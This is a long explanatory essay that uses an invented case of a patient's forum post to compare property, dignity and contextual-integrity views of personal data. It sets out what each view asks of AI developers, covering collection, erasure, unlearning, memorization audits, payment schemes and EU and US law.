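# Personal data as property, as dignity or as contextual flow, and what each view asks of AI model training

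## How personal data enter a model, and the three claims people make over them

Personal data are information about an identifiable living person, such as a name, a home address or a medical record. Companies train large language models, the programs behind chatbots, on trillions of words, which they take mostly from public web pages. Those pages contain personal data about many people who never dealt with the companies. What a company owes these people depends partly on why people have a claim over data about them, and lawyers and philosophers have given three main answers. Some hold that the data are the person's property. Others hold that they are part of the person's dignity, which nobody may trade away. A third group holds that information should move only as allowed by the norms of the setting in which someone shared it.

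An invented case shows where the answers differ. In 2014 Ana, who lives in a small town in the European Union, posted on a patient forum that anyone could read without an account. She gave her name, home town and diagnosis, and asked how others coped with the treatment. A web crawler, a program that visits web pages and saves copies, saved the post, and some years later a company trained a language model on a dataset that contained it.

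### From the forum to the chatbot

At first, the forum's operator holds the only copy of the post, on the forum's server. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (Hong, Hutson and colleagues, 2025), an audit of a large web-scraped dataset, distinguishes the data subject, whom the information is about, from the uploader, who puts it online, and the site host, who sets the terms of access. Ana is both data subject and uploader. If her sister had written the post, Ana would be only the data subject and might not know the post existed. The host can ask crawlers to stay away by adding a file named robots.txt, but the file has no legal force, and many sites began using it against AI scraping only in 2023.

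The second copy comes from the crawl. Common Crawl, a nonprofit, has collected web pages since 2008 and keeps petabytes of them on Amazon's servers and several academic clouds, where anyone can download them for free. Its crawler obeys robots.txt and now processes about three billion pages per crawl. It stores each page in an archive file that Common Crawl describes as append-only and immutable once written. If Ana deleted her post from the forum in 2016, the archived copy would remain unchanged.

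Raw archives make poor training material, so dataset compilers filter them. The compilers of *FineWeb*, a public dataset of 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), extracted the text from 96 Common Crawl snapshots, dropped low-quality pages and removed near-duplicates within each crawl. According to *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024), they also masked email addresses and public IP addresses, the numbers that identify devices on the internet. FineWeb's multilingual successor, FineWeb-2, covers crawls from summer 2013 to April 2024, a period that includes Ana's post. *EngGPT2* (2026), a paper on a model trained partly on FineWeb-2, warns that names and phone numbers may remain in that dataset.

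*Dolma* (2024) documents another open dataset, whose compilers searched for email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses. They replaced each one with a marker on pages that had five or fewer, and dropped pages that had six or more. About 0.02% of documents had details replaced and 0.001% were dropped. The search would not detect a name, a town or a diagnosis, so Ana's post would get through unless other patients had left six or more phone numbers, email addresses or IP addresses on the same page, or a quality filter rejected the page.

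Hong and colleagues show how much personal data can get past automatic filters. They audited CommonPool, a set of 12.8 billion captioned images drawn from Common Crawl snapshots of 2014 to 2022. They found credit card and passport numbers, and estimated that at least 136,000 images show people's résumés and that automatic face-blurring had missed at least 100 million real faces. These figures are for images and don't include a rate for forum text, but the forum text comes from the same archive and also relies on automatic filters, with nobody checking page by page.

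By this stage the holders are hard to count. Users had downloaded CommonPool and its smaller versions more than 2.2 million times when Hong and colleagues wrote. They also describe a person who found their own medical records through LAION-5B, an earlier image dataset, and wanted them taken down. One of the dataset's creators replied that responsibility lay with the hosting website, since they "are not hosting any of these images". The reply was at least accurate, because LAION-5B is a list of links. FineWeb contains the text itself, so its compilers could not give Ana the same answer. They offer a form for removal requests, but it can help her only if she knows that the dataset exists.

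Next the developer downloads the dataset, usually mixes it with others, and trains the model. The model receives a passage and assigns a probability to each token that could come next. The training program then adjusts the weights, the numbers that determine the model's output, so that the token that actually came next becomes slightly more probable. It repeats this across the whole dataset. When the passage is Ana's post, the adjustment makes her diagnosis a slightly more likely continuation of her name and town. The developer now has both a copy of the post in its training data and a set of weights that the post has influenced, and deleting the copy does not change the weights.

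Nobody could open the file of weights and find a line about Ana. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, reasons in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) that an AI model usually contains no records that one could isolate, only parameters that represent probabilistic relationships. But it adds that personal data may remain "absorbed" in those parameters and that someone may be able to extract the data. Whether the weights then count as personal data has to be assessed case by case, according to the EDPB. The developer holds the weights, and if it publishes them, so does everyone who downloads them.

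A company, either the developer or one of its customers, makes a chatbot by putting an interface around the model. Suppose a prospective employer types in Ana's name and town. The chatbot may reply with her diagnosis, with a different illness assembled from statistical associations, or with nothing about her health. The answer then exists on the employer's screen and, in many services, in the company's logs. The EDPB expects models to output both accurate and inaccurate personal data, sometimes because an attacker extracts them and sometimes by accident in ordinary use.

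After releasing a model, a developer can fine-tune it, which means continuing to train the existing weights on new material. Whatever those weights retain about Ana carries over unless the new training happens to displace it. The developer can also train a new model from scratch. The new model does not use the old weights, but it is trained on Ana's post again if the post is still in the dataset, or if someone compiles a new dataset from the 2014 crawl. A later crawl can also pick up the chatbot's answer about Ana if a user pastes it into a web page. The EDPB sorts all these steps into a development phase, which runs up to the model's release, and a deployment phase, which covers its use.

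### The terms of EU data protection law

The legal terms for Ana's case come mainly from the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, which replaced a 1995 directive. Although Ana's post and the crawl are older than the regulation, it covers training on the post today because it governs "processing", which includes collecting, storing, using and erasing data. It also applies to organizations outside the EU when they offer goods or services to people there or monitor their behaviour, so an American developer that sells its chatbot in Ana's country must comply.

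*Personal data* are "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person". In the European Commission's public guide, *Data protection explained*, the term covers only living people and includes separate details that together identify someone. Ana's home town and diagnosis could therefore be personal data even without her name, if few people in the town have the illness. In November 2025, the Commission proposed narrowing the definition. The member states' governments decided in October 2026 to keep the existing one, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* (2026). The European Parliament had not yet settled its position at that point.

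A *controller* is whoever determines the purposes and means of processing personal data, alone or with others. The Commission gives the example of a brewery that hires a payroll company. The brewery is the controller because it decides whom to pay and when, and the payroll company is a processor because it acts on the brewery's instructions. In Ana's case, the forum, the crawler's operator, the dataset's compiler and the developer each seem to decide the purposes and means of their own step. She may therefore face four controllers, and she has probably heard of only one of them.

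*Special-category data* reveal things such as health, religion, political opinions or sexual orientation, and the GDPR prohibits their use unless an exception applies. Ana's diagnosis is in this category. One exception would apply if she gave explicit consent, and another if she had "manifestly made public" the data herself. The EDPB, following the EU's Court of Justice, says the second depends on whether she clearly intended to make the data accessible to the general public.

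Apart from that prohibition, every use of personal data needs one of six *grounds*: the person's consent, a contract with the person, a legal obligation, someone's vital interests, a public task, or the legitimate interests of the controller or a third party. A developer that scraped Ana's post has no contract with her and never asked for her consent, so it will usually rely on *legitimate interests*. This ground applies only if the processing is necessary for the interest and Ana's interests and rights do not override it.

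### Three accounts of the wrong

If Ana has a complaint, the three theories describe it differently. In *A Relational Theory of Data Governance*, Viljoen (2021) pairs two of them as "propertarian" and "dignitarian" reform programmes. The third, contextual flow, comes from the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum.

On the property view, the company wronged Ana by taking something that belonged to her. Her post had some value to the company, which used it without asking or paying her. It should have got her permission on terms she accepted. Campaigners often use the language of property. When EU governments backed a rule in October 2026 that would make it easier to use personal data for AI, the privacy group noyb objected in *EU Member States approve "digital expropriation" for AI companies* (2026). In the same statement, noyb also appeals to a fundamental right to data protection, which is a different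 idea, and people often mix the two in public argument.

On the dignity view, information about Ana's illness is an extension of her, not a possession like a bicycle. When the company turned her experience into an input for a product, it used her for purposes that had nothing to do with her. She is wronged at that point, even if the chatbot never mentions her. Paying her would not undo the wrong, because the complaint is that the company treated part of a person as a thing with a price.

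Nissenbaum's account, *contextual integrity*, set out in *Privacy in Context* (2010), starts from the forum. It examines *information flows*, in which a kind of information about someone passes from a sender to a recipient on certain terms. Patients told other patients about their illnesses in exchange for advice, on the understanding that readers had come for the same reason. The company moved what they had confided into a commercial product that answers anyone, including employers and insurers. On this view, the move is not justified just because the page was public, since people can share something openly within a setting and still expect it to be used only for that setting's purposes.

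Small changes to the facts show how the three claims differ. If the forum's moderators had copied Ana's post into a guide for newly diagnosed patients without asking her, she could still object as its owner, but the flow of information from patient to patient would hardly have changed. If the company had paid Ana a sum she was happy with, her property claim would be satisfied. On the dignity view the payment might make things worse, and on Nissenbaum's view we would still have to ask whether the norms of a patients' forum allow such a sale.

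### Three kinds of legal rule

The theories also lead to different law, and a distinction from outside privacy scholarship makes the difference precise. Calabresi and Melamed (1972), in *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability*, begin with the *entitlement*, the law's decision about who prevails when interests conflict. The law must then choose how to protect the winner. Under a *property rule*, anyone who wants the entitlement must buy it at a price the holder accepts. Under a *liability rule*, someone may take or destroy it without the holder's agreement by paying a value that the state sets. Under an *inalienability rule*, the law forbids the transfer, in some or all circumstances, even between a willing buyer and a willing seller.

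Calabresi and Melamed give the example of a house owned by a man called Taney. A neighbour who wants it must agree a price with him, which is a property rule. The government can take it for a public purpose if it pays compensation, which is a liability rule. If Taney is drunk or incompetent, he cannot validly sell it, which is a rule of inalienability. The same house has all three kinds of protection in different situations, and Calabresi and Melamed think most entitlements are mixed in this way.

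The same three rules can apply to Ana's post as to the house. Under a property rule, the developer needs her permission before training on it. Under a liability rule, the developer can train without asking but must pay her an amount set by a court or a statutory tariff. Under an inalienability rule, she could not sell some uses of her diagnosis even if she wanted to. The property view leads most directly to a property rule, but can fall back on a liability rule where asking millions of people individually is impractical. The dignity view leads to an inalienability rule, at least for some uses. Contextual integrity does not match any one rule, because what it permits depends on the flow. Passing Ana's advice to another patient may not require her agreement, while passing her diagnosis to an insurer may be wrong even if she agrees.

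### Four practices

The theories place concrete demands on a developer in four practices, each of which concerns Ana's post at a different stage. *Collection* covers the crawl, the filtering and the choice of what to train on. *Answering erasure requests* begins when Ana asks one of the controllers to delete her data, a right the GDPR grants under certain conditions. The appropriate response may differ for the archive, the dataset, the weights and the chatbot's answers. *Unlearning* means altering a trained model to remove the influence of particular data, here a single post among billions of documents. *Auditing for memorization* means testing whether a model has retained specific training text that someone could recover from it. Until somebody runs such a test, neither Ana nor the developer knows whether her diagnosis can be recovered from the model.

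## The view that personal data are property

Companies have bought and sold personal data for decades. *Property, Privacy, and Personal Data* (Schwartz, 2004) reports that in the early 2000s marketers could buy lists of gamblers, or of women who buy wigs, usually for $80 per thousand names. The people on the lists normally got nothing. Supporters of the property view mostly accept this trade, but they think the people described by the data should be the sellers. If Ana owned the facts in her forum post, a developer that wanted them would have to ask her.

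Litman (2000), in *Information Privacy/Information Property*, recalls that the privacy scholar Alan Westin suggested in the 1960s that personal data be treated as property, and that the law professor Arthur Miller called the idea "facile and legalistic". Litman attributes its return in the late 1990s to the lack of political support for regulation in the United States. A property right seemed to offer a way to protect privacy without a regulator.

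### The case for ownership

The best-known defence comes from another American law professor, Lawrence Lessig, who proposed a property right in personal data in 1999 and restated the case in *Code v2* (Lessig, 2006). There he takes copyright as the model. A studio that wants to film a John Grisham novel has to pay whatever Grisham asks, so it has a strong reason to get his consent before it starts. A company that used someone's data without consent would be a "privacy pirate", and the owner could use many of the same tools against it that copyright holders use.

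Much of Lessig's argument rests on people valuing privacy differently. One person guards a phone number that another gives to anyone who asks. Under a property rule, each can set a price, just as the owner of an old Chevrolet can turn down every offer below $10,000, even if nobody else thinks the car is worth that. Ana might let a research hospital train a model on her post for free, charge an insurer €10,000, and refuse any offer from a company that screens job applicants. A liability rule, which sets one official price for everyone, would not let her treat them differently.

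Bargaining of this kind should also send data where they are worth most. If the post is worth €50 to a developer and keeping it private is worth €20 to Ana, any price in between leaves both better off. If privacy is worth €500 to her, they make no deal and the post stays out of the dataset, which is also the right result. Lessig accepts that this works only where negotiating is easy and no public value weighs against the trade. He hoped software would make negotiating easy. One technical standard, the Platform for Privacy Preferences (P3P), would have let a browser automatically compare each site's data policy with its user's wishes, but it never came into wide use.

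His remaining reason is that privacy would be safer if people defended it with a fraction of the passion they brought to copyright. "People need to take ownership of this right, and protect it," he writes.

### Restricted property and paid labour

Critics rejected Lessig's proposal, "resoundingly" by his own account. He still disagreed with them, but he settled for a compromise in which a site's machine-readable privacy promise would become an enforceable contract. This would protect Ana much less than a property right, because a contract binds only the people who made it. She could have had one with the forum, but not with the crawler's operator, the dataset's compiler or the developer. A property right would bind all of them, even those who had never heard of her.

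Schwartz builds his version on that feature. He treats property as a bundle of separate rights that the law can shape, rather than as an owner's total control. Under his proposal, a person may hand over data for an initial use, but no unaffiliated company may use the data or pass them on unless the person opts in. Nobody can sign this protection away in advance, and it follows the data from one holder to the next. In his example, someone who buys Star Trek memorabilia from a telemarketer agrees to the use of her details to process the order, but the company must ask her permission for any unrelated use.

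Schwartz adds institutions to police the market and a right of exit, so that people can end a bad bargain. The state would set damages, because courts had dismissed privacy claims after finding the actual harm trivial. In Calabresi and Melamed's terms, his scheme combines all three kinds of rule. The need for Ana's agreement is a property rule, the fixed damages are a liability rule, and the ban on blanket permission is an inalienability rule.

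Cofone (2020) argues in *Beyond Data Ownership* that proposals for data ownership usually ask for stronger consent and a marketplace, but not for a property right that holds against everyone. Schwartz's design looks like an exception.

Other writers treat the posts, translations and photo captions that train AI systems as labour, for which the platforms pay only in free services. They include the computer scientist Jaron Lanier, in *Who Owns the Future?* (2013), and the law professor Eric Posner and the economist Glen Weyl, in *Radical Markets* (2018). If the platforms paid wages, the people whose data make automation possible would share in the income from it. They might also supply better data, since pay would give them a reason to do the work well. In *A Blueprint for a Better Digital Society* (2018), Lanier and Weyl called their payment scheme "data dignity" and proposed union-like associations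 that would bargain for their members. They mean the dignity of a worker who gets credit and pay, which is not what the dignity view means by the word.

### What a developer would owe Ana

Before training, the developer would need a licence. Under Lessig's version, it would need Ana's permission at a price she accepts. Under Schwartz's, the forum could show her post to other patients, but copying it into a dataset would be a new use by an unaffiliated company, and she would have to opt in. Later holders would also need to know that rights attach to the post, so Schwartz suggests a barcode-like tag that stays with the data. Anyone compiling a dataset under the property view would have to keep these tags through every filter and drop personal posts without one. Today's datasets carry no such tags, so nearly all personal posts would be dropped.

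A right of exit lets Ana end the licence to her post. Everyone who holds the post would then have to stop using it, and the developer could not include it in the next training run. Common Crawl never changes its archive files once they are written, so it would have to alter how it stores pages or at least stop distributing the page with her post.

The weights are harder, because they already reflect the post. When a lease runs out, a tenant must leave or, if the landlord agrees, keep paying rent. By analogy, the developer must remove the post's influence from the model or keep paying for as long as the model is in use. If Ana chooses between these, a property rule protects her. If the developer may keep the model by paying a sum that a court sets, she has only the protection of a liability rule, even if she is still called the owner. And if no technique can reliably remove one post, she can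 choose only between taking the money and demanding that the developer retire the model.

Finally, she would need an audit, because an owner who cannot see how others use her property cannot charge for it. The audit would have to show whether the developer trained on her post and how much the post contributed. If the developer has kept its dataset, a text search can check for the post, but measuring the post's contribution is much harder.

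### Measuring one post's contribution

The obvious test, called leave-one-out, is to train the model with the post and again without it, then compare the results. Each run of a large model costs many millions of dollars. Training also involves random choices, so even two runs on identical data produce somewhat different models, and the difference made by one post among trillions of words would be too small to detect against that variation.

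Leave-one-out also gives strange answers when records overlap. Suppose Ana and her sister posted the same fact, which adds 1 to the model's score whether it appears once or twice. Removing either post leaves the score unchanged, so both sisters get zero credit. *Data Shapley* (Ghorbani and Zou, 2019) borrows a remedy from game theory, the Shapley value, which averages what a record adds over every possible order of adding the records. Ana's post adds 1 if it comes before her sister's and 0 if it comes after, so each post is worth one half. This seems fair, but calculating it exactly requires training a separate model on every subset of the data, and twenty records already have more than a million subsets.

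In practice, researchers estimate how much a record affected a model's output. Influence functions, which Koh and Liang applied to modern machine learning in 2017, use a single trained model to estimate how its weights would shift if one record counted slightly less, and how that shift would change a particular output. These estimates were unreliable for large networks. Ilyas and Engstrom found in *MAGIC* (2025) that existing methods' predictions often correlated only weakly with the actual effect of removing data. Their own method, which traces the calculation back through the whole training run, came close to the true effect, though they tested it on small models and fine-tuning runs. It has to go back through the run for each output it explains, so a company could hardly use it to price every answer a chatbot gives.

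Such a method can also mislead when used as evidence. In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025), Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues searched the training data for the sources of facts that a model with eight billion weights could state. An old keyword-matching method was better at finding passages that contained the fact, while their influence method was better at finding passages that changed the model's answer. These were often different passages. An auditor who ranked documents by influence might therefore miss Ana's post, even though it states her diagnosis.

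The result also depends on what the auditor counts as value. Ana's post contributes almost nothing to the model's general ability, since the model learns about her illness from thousands of other pages, but it may contribute nearly everything to an answer about Ana. A payment based on general ability would therefore be tiny even if the model exposed her completely, because it would be based on the post's usefulness to the developer and not on the harm to her. Lanier has suggested crediting only the most distinctive and influential contributors to a valuable output. That would keep the number of payments manageable, but Ana would qualify only when somebody asked the chatbot about her.

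### What Ana would be paid

Suppose a model brings in $10 billion a year and its developer gives a tenth of this to the people whose text it trained on. If the training set has 15 trillion tokens, the size of FineWeb, and the developer pays by length, Ana would receive two cents a year for her 300-token post. She would receive 20 cents if the developer gave away all of the model's revenue.

A *data dividend* avoids the measurement by giving everyone the same amount. Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, called for one in 2019, but the proposal did not become law. If the same $1 billion were divided among a billion eligible people, Ana would get a dollar a year. Other arrangements give people a stake in the company. In one settlement, for example, Clearview AI promised a share of its equity to people whose faces it had scraped. Neither a dividend nor a stake gives Ana any say over her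 post.

The best-known settlement in this area paid far more. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, authors sued the developer of the chatbot Claude, and in July 2026 a federal judge approved a $1.5 billion settlement covering 482,460 books, or about $3,000 each. If a book has 100,000 tokens, that is three cents a token. At this rate, Ana would receive a single payment of $9 for her post, and a developer would owe $450 billion for a dataset the size of FineWeb.

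The rate does not transfer, though, because Anthropic was settling claims over books it had downloaded from two pirate libraries, not paying for a licence to train. JURIST's *Judge approves record $1.5 billion AI copyright settlement involving Anthropic* (2026) reports that an earlier judge in the case, William Alsup, had held that AI companies may train on books they buy legally. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026) states that the authors gave up claims about past pirating and copying of the listed books, but kept any claims about what Anthropic's models output and about its conduct from 25 August 2025. Anthropic stated that no part of the pirated collections was in the training data of any model it had released commercially.

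The $3,000 per book is based more on copyright law than on what a book adds to a model. American law sets damages of at least $750 per work for ordinary infringement and up to $150,000 in the worst cases, and the court noted that the settlement paid four times the $750. The amount was the same for a famous novel and an obscure monograph. After lawyers' fees, expenses and a reserve for costs, about $2,855 per listed book remains for authors and publishers to divide.

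Ana has no comparable statute to rely on. She probably owns the copyright in the wording of her post, but copyright does not cover the fact that she is ill, and if her sister had written the post, the copyright would be her sister's. The settlement also covered only books registered with the US Copyright Office. Even the authors got only part of what they would be owed under the property view. Anthropic must destroy the pirated files and the copies made from them. Objectors also asked for licensing schemes, credit in the chatbot's answers and deletion of models, but the court said these went beyond the settlement.

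### Resale, cost and price

Property owners can usually sell what they own, and buyers can usually resell it. The law professor Pamela Samuelson, in *Privacy as Intellectual Property?* (2000), saw this as a basic mismatch with personal data, because someone who gives data to one company for one purpose rarely wants it passed to others. For example, Ana might license her post to a medical charity, which might then sell it to an insurer. Litman concluded that property rights would "encourage the market in personal data rather than constraining it", and preferred to build on the law of breach of confidence, though she expected it to give only modest protection. Solove, in *Privacy as Property?*, adds that buyers might insist on a complete sale. At present a company cannot make people bargain away a statutory right to have their data deleted, but if data were property, people might be able to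 sell that right too.

Schwartz's scheme addresses resale by keeping the restrictions attached to the data. Solove, too, wonders whether consumers could keep certain rights after a sale, as a neighbour may keep a right of way over land that changes hands. Schwartz's scheme is weaker on the first consent. He concedes that companies are good at getting consent on their own terms, and that customers who need a bank account will agree to almost any privacy policy. Cofone thinks that property rules alone cannot protect people against later misuse. He would add a right to sue for privacy harm and tighter limits on the purposes for which companies may use data. With so many limits, the property right comes to resemble an ordinary data protection statute that also lets people charge for their data.

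The cost of making deals is a more serious problem for AI training than for the trades Schwartz discussed. In 1978 the judge and economist Richard Posner, Eric Posner's father, argued that a magazine should be free to sell its subscriber list because asking each subscriber would cost too much relative to the list's value. Schwartz replied that the trade was profitable enough to pay for asking, that people opt in when they have good reasons and can change their minds, and that a tick-box on a website costs almost nothing. These replies are convincing for magazines, which have their subscribers' addresses. But a company that has crawled the web may know only that someone called Ana in a certain town wrote a post in 2014, which leaves it no practical way to ask her.

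The *Bartz* settlement gives an idea of what it costs to find people. Its administrator drew on more than 170 publishers, authors' associations, ISBN records, the Copyright Office and Amazon, and sent notices to nearly 595,000 potential claimants. The US District Court for the Northern District of California accepted an estimate of about $15 million for the administrator's expenses, roughly $31 per book, for authors whose names are on the covers of registered books. Spending even one dollar to find Ana would make no sense if her payment were two cents.

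Supporters can reply that collecting societies already license whole catalogues of songs and divide the fees, so nobody has to negotiate with each songwriter. Lanier and Weyl's associations could do the same for data, which would cost much less than separate negotiations. But a blanket licence works because members do not decide about each use, so Ana would again receive a share of a price that others set. She would lose the individual choice that was Lessig's main reason for preferring property.

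Another difficulty, raised by economists, is that data are *non-rival*, meaning that one person's use leaves just as much for everyone else. A hundred developers can train on Ana's post without using it up, so if she keeps it to herself or sells it to a single buyer, she may deprive everyone else of its benefits. Yet in the model in Jones and Tonetti's *Nonrivalry and the Economics of Data* (2020), consumer ownership leads to an outcome close to the best possible one. Companies that own data hoard them for fear of helping competitors, whereas consumers who own the data sell them to many buyers while taking account of their own privacy. This result depends on selling being easy, and it is not easy for Ana. Lessig would add that her privacy, unlike her data, does get used up, because she has a little less of it each time another company obtains her diagnosis.

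Ownership may also fail to secure people a decent price for their data. *Too Much Data* (Acemoglu et al., 2022) studies what happens when one person's data reveal something about another. In a simplified version of its model, suppose an insurer wants to predict Ana's health, which has a correlation of 0.9 with her sister's, and Ana would charge €100 to reveal everything. Once her sister has sold her own data, 19 per cent of the insurer's uncertainty about Ana remains (1 − 0.9²). Ana has only that much left to protect, so she will now sell for €19. Her sister can make the same calculation, so both sell cheaply and may end up more exposed than if they had decided together.

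Acemoglu and co-authors find that competition between buyers does not solve this, and that in some conditions people would be better off if the data market closed. A bargaining association could hold out for a better price, but only if it included most of the people whose data reveal information about one another. A further objection is that such data may not belong to any one person.

### The Hawley-Blumenthal bill

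The *AI Accountability and Personal Data Protection Act*, a US Senate bill that the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal introduced in July 2025, would turn part of the property view into law. It would let people sue anyone who exploits their data without "express, prior consent". Exploitation would include training a generative AI system that its provider sells or otherwise uses, and generating data about a person. The bill covers any information that someone could reasonably link to an individual, as well as copyrighted work, registered or not. It has no exception for material on public web pages, so it would cover Ana's post as both personal information and copyrighted work.

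Someone who won a case could recover the highest of actual damages, three times the profits from the use, or $1,000. The court could add punitive damages and order the company to stop. Companies could not rely on consent buried in a privacy policy or required for a service that did not need the data. They also could not force people into private arbitration, which in the United States often keeps small claims out of court.

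The bill formally creates a tort, a civil wrong for which the victim can sue, but its substance is closer to property. Bambauer, a law professor, distinguishes the two by what counts as harm. A property framework treats the loss of control as a harm in itself, while a tort framework manages the risks of an activity and gives nobody an automatic right to exclude others. Under the bill, Ana would only have to show that her data were used without her consent, not that the chatbot had ever mentioned her. In *Hawley, Blumenthal Unveil Bipartisan Bill Empowering Working Americans to Sue Big Tech*, a statement from Senator Hawley's office, Blumenthal used Lessig's language of control, promising rules that would "put consumers back in control of their data".

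The $1,000 minimum avoids the problem of tiny payments because it does not depend on how much a post contributes. But if a hundred million people each won the minimum from one developer, that developer would owe $100 billion. Few developers would take that risk, so they would probably remove whatever personal data they could find and pay for hardly any of it. That would suit people who wanted control over their data, but those who hoped for a share of the wealth would get little. The bill also does not address training that took place before it becomes law, and American courts usually presume that a new statute does not apply retroactively. Ana might therefore have to wait to make a claim until another model is trained on her post.

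The Senate referred the bill to its Judiciary Committee on the day the senators introduced it, and the wtfvote.us tracking page, *AI Accountability and Personal Data Protection Act*, lists no later action. If Congress does not pass the bill before the current term ends in early January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

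## The view that personal data are part of a person's dignity

*The Right to Privacy* (Warren and Brandeis, 1890) argues that courts protect "an inviolate personality" when they stop someone from publishing another person's diary, although judges usually said they were protecting property. It gives the example of a husband whose diary mentions an evening when he and his wife ate apart. Nobody could lawfully print the entry or reveal what it recorded. Copyright explains only the ban on printing, since it does not cover facts. The article's view fits Ana's complaint better than copyright does, since she cares about who learns of her illness, not who copies her prose.

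Warren and Brandeis wanted a right that people could enforce against strangers. The law of contract and confidence had been enough while photographers needed the sitter's cooperation, but newer cameras could photograph people who had made no agreement with the photographer. Ana likewise had no agreement with the operator of the crawler that copied her post. Under the proposed right, victims could win damages for hurt feelings without proving any other loss, and publishers could not defend themselves by showing that the story was true or that they had meant no harm.

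Warren and Brandeis held that the right to privacy ends when people publish the facts themselves. They made an exception for private communications with a restricted purpose, but a forum that anyone could read without an account hardly qualifies, so Ana would probably lose under their 1890 version. Later dignity theories help her more because they protect her decisions about each new use as well as her secrets.

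### Wrongs without harm, and wrongs without a price

American courts went on to decide hundreds of privacy cases. In 1960 William Prosser, a leading authority on torts, sorted them into four wrongs: intruding on someone, publicizing private facts, showing a person in a false light, and using a person's name or likeness for gain. Prosser thought the law against each wrong protected a familiar interest, such as reputation or peace of mind, so privacy was not a distinct interest. The law professor Edward Bloustein replied in *Privacy as an Aspect of Human Dignity* (1964) that all four wrongs violate the same interest, a person's dignity.

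*The Internet Revolution and Jewish Law*, a collection edited by Walter Jacob, explains why the dispute between Prosser and Bloustein mattered. Prosser thought intrusion cases were about mental distress, so he could not see why courts compensated people who had suffered no serious distress. Bloustein could explain these awards, because on his view a landlord who hides a microphone in a tenant's bedroom wrongs the tenant even if the recordings are dull and nobody else hears them. Bloustein also thought it degrading to put someone's photograph in an advertisement without permission, because it makes the person part of commerce against their will. Ana could make a similar objection to the training of a commercial chatbot on her data.

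This explains why Ana need not show harm, but not why a generous payment would not settle the matter. To explain that, defenders of the view usually turn to Immanuel Kant, who holds in *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785) that everything has "either a price or a dignity". Anything with a price can be replaced by an equivalent, as a new bicycle can replace a stolen one, but what has dignity has no equivalent. Bader, in *The Dignity of Humanity*, argues that this kind of dignity is a status and not an amount of value, so it is not simply a very high price.

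An employer who humiliates a worker and then pays €1,000 in compensation has not bought a right to humiliate the worker. Similarly, a court could award Ana damages, a remedy Warren and Brandeis wanted, to acknowledge that the developer had wronged her. Paying them would not give the developer a right to use her post, so it would still have to stop.

Kant attributes dignity to persons because they are capable of morality, and says that skill and diligence in work have a market price. If Ana's post counted as work, he would have no obvious objection to Lanier's plan to pay her for it. The dignity view therefore needs a further premise to apply his argument to personal data, namely that information about Ana is part of her and not something she makes.

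The philosopher Luciano Floridi argued in 2005 that people are partly made up of their information, so the "my" in "my data" is like the "my" in "my body", not the "my" in "my car". On this view, a serious breach of privacy is closer to kidnapping than to trespass. Taken literally, this seems too strong. If Ana has been ill, her sister's memories of the illness are information about Ana, but they are also part of the sister's own life.

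### The census judgment

Germany's highest court developed a version of this view that avoids the difficulty. West Germany planned a full census for 1983. The form asked for people's names, religious membership, main source of income, education, job and route to work, and anyone who refused to answer risked a fine. The census law let officials check the answers against local population registers and pass individual records, without names, to ministries and municipalities. Many people complained to the court before the census began.

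The Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of the First Senate of 15 December 1983* (1983) recognized a right to "informational self-determination", which in principle lets individuals decide on the disclosure and use of their personal data. The court derived it from two constitutional guarantees, human dignity and the free development of one's personality. It reasoned that people may change their behavior when they cannot tell who knows what about them. For example, someone who expects the authorities to record who attends a demonstration may stay at home. This reduces both individual freedom and participation in democracy.

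The judges also held that no data are too trivial to protect. Computers can link records from many sources, so how sensitive a detail is depends on its possible uses as well as its content. Ana's home town is harmless by itself, but an employer who sees it together with her name can tell exactly which patient wrote the post.

The court did not give people complete control over their data. It reasoned that information about a person "mirrors social reality" and so cannot belong to that person exclusively. Parliament may restrict the right by a clear and proportionate law that serves an overriding public interest. The court treated statistics differently because nobody can list in advance every purpose that a census will serve. The state may therefore collect the answers without naming each purpose, but it must keep them confidential, delete names and other identifiers early and make the data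 anonymous as soon as possible, so that nobody becomes "a mere information object".

On this basis, the court upheld the questionnaire but demanded more safeguards. It struck down the comparison with local registers and the transfers to ministries and municipalities, but allowed transfers for scientific research. The government called off the 1983 count and held the census in 1987, according to the data protection blog Adatvédelem mindenkinek (2023).

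The judgment concerned a state that forced people to answer, whereas Ana wrote voluntarily and the developer is a private company. In 2019 the same court held that informational self-determination also affects disputes between private parties, though more weakly, because a company has its own rights that courts weigh against the individual's.

### European honour and American liberty

Many Americans would find the German court's approach foreign. Whitman (2004), in *The Two Western Cultures of Privacy*, argues that Americans mainly fear the state's intrusion into their homes, whereas the French and Germans fear losing control of how others see them. Whitman traces the European attitude to the honour of aristocrats, which the law gradually extended to everyone. Whitman disputes the common explanation that this attitude was a reaction to Nazism, since much of it developed earlier and some of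 it developed under fascism.

European privacy law also developed in opposition to the market. In the 1860s Alexandre Dumas, the author of *The Three Musketeers*, posed for some compromising photographs with the actress Adah Isaacs Menken. The photographer held the copyright and sold the pictures widely, and Dumas admitted in court that he had sold the rights. The Paris appeals court nevertheless ordered the photographer to sell the rights back. It reasoned that someone who has momentarily forgotten his dignity must be able to withdraw his consent, so people could still sell such pictures but could also reverse the sale.

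The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, binding since 2009, begins by declaring human dignity inviolable. It also forbids making the human body and its parts a source of financial gain. Its article on personal data contains no such ban, and requires that data be processed fairly, with consent or on "some other legitimate basis laid down by law".

### When Ana says yes

All these writers think that Ana is more than the owner of her data, but they disagree about whether the training respects her dignity if she agrees to it. Kant's work can support either side. He calls autonomy the ground of human dignity, which suggests that the developer respects Ana by doing what she decides. But he also holds that people may not dispose of themselves, for example by maiming themselves, which suggests that some consent is invalid even when freely given. So one version of the view treats dignity as control,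 and the other treats it as a limit on what anyone can agree to.

The control version can look like the property view under a nobler name. In *Privacy in Atlantis*, Kang and Buchner (2004) imagine a debate in which a royal counsellor asks how consent that respects dignity differs from consent that respects property. The philosopher points to the supervisory authorities and court remedies in European law, and the counsellor answers that copyright has similar mechanisms. The Dumas case offers a better reply. An owner can sell a thing permanently, whereas on the control version Ana's permission covers a stated purpose and she can always withdraw it.

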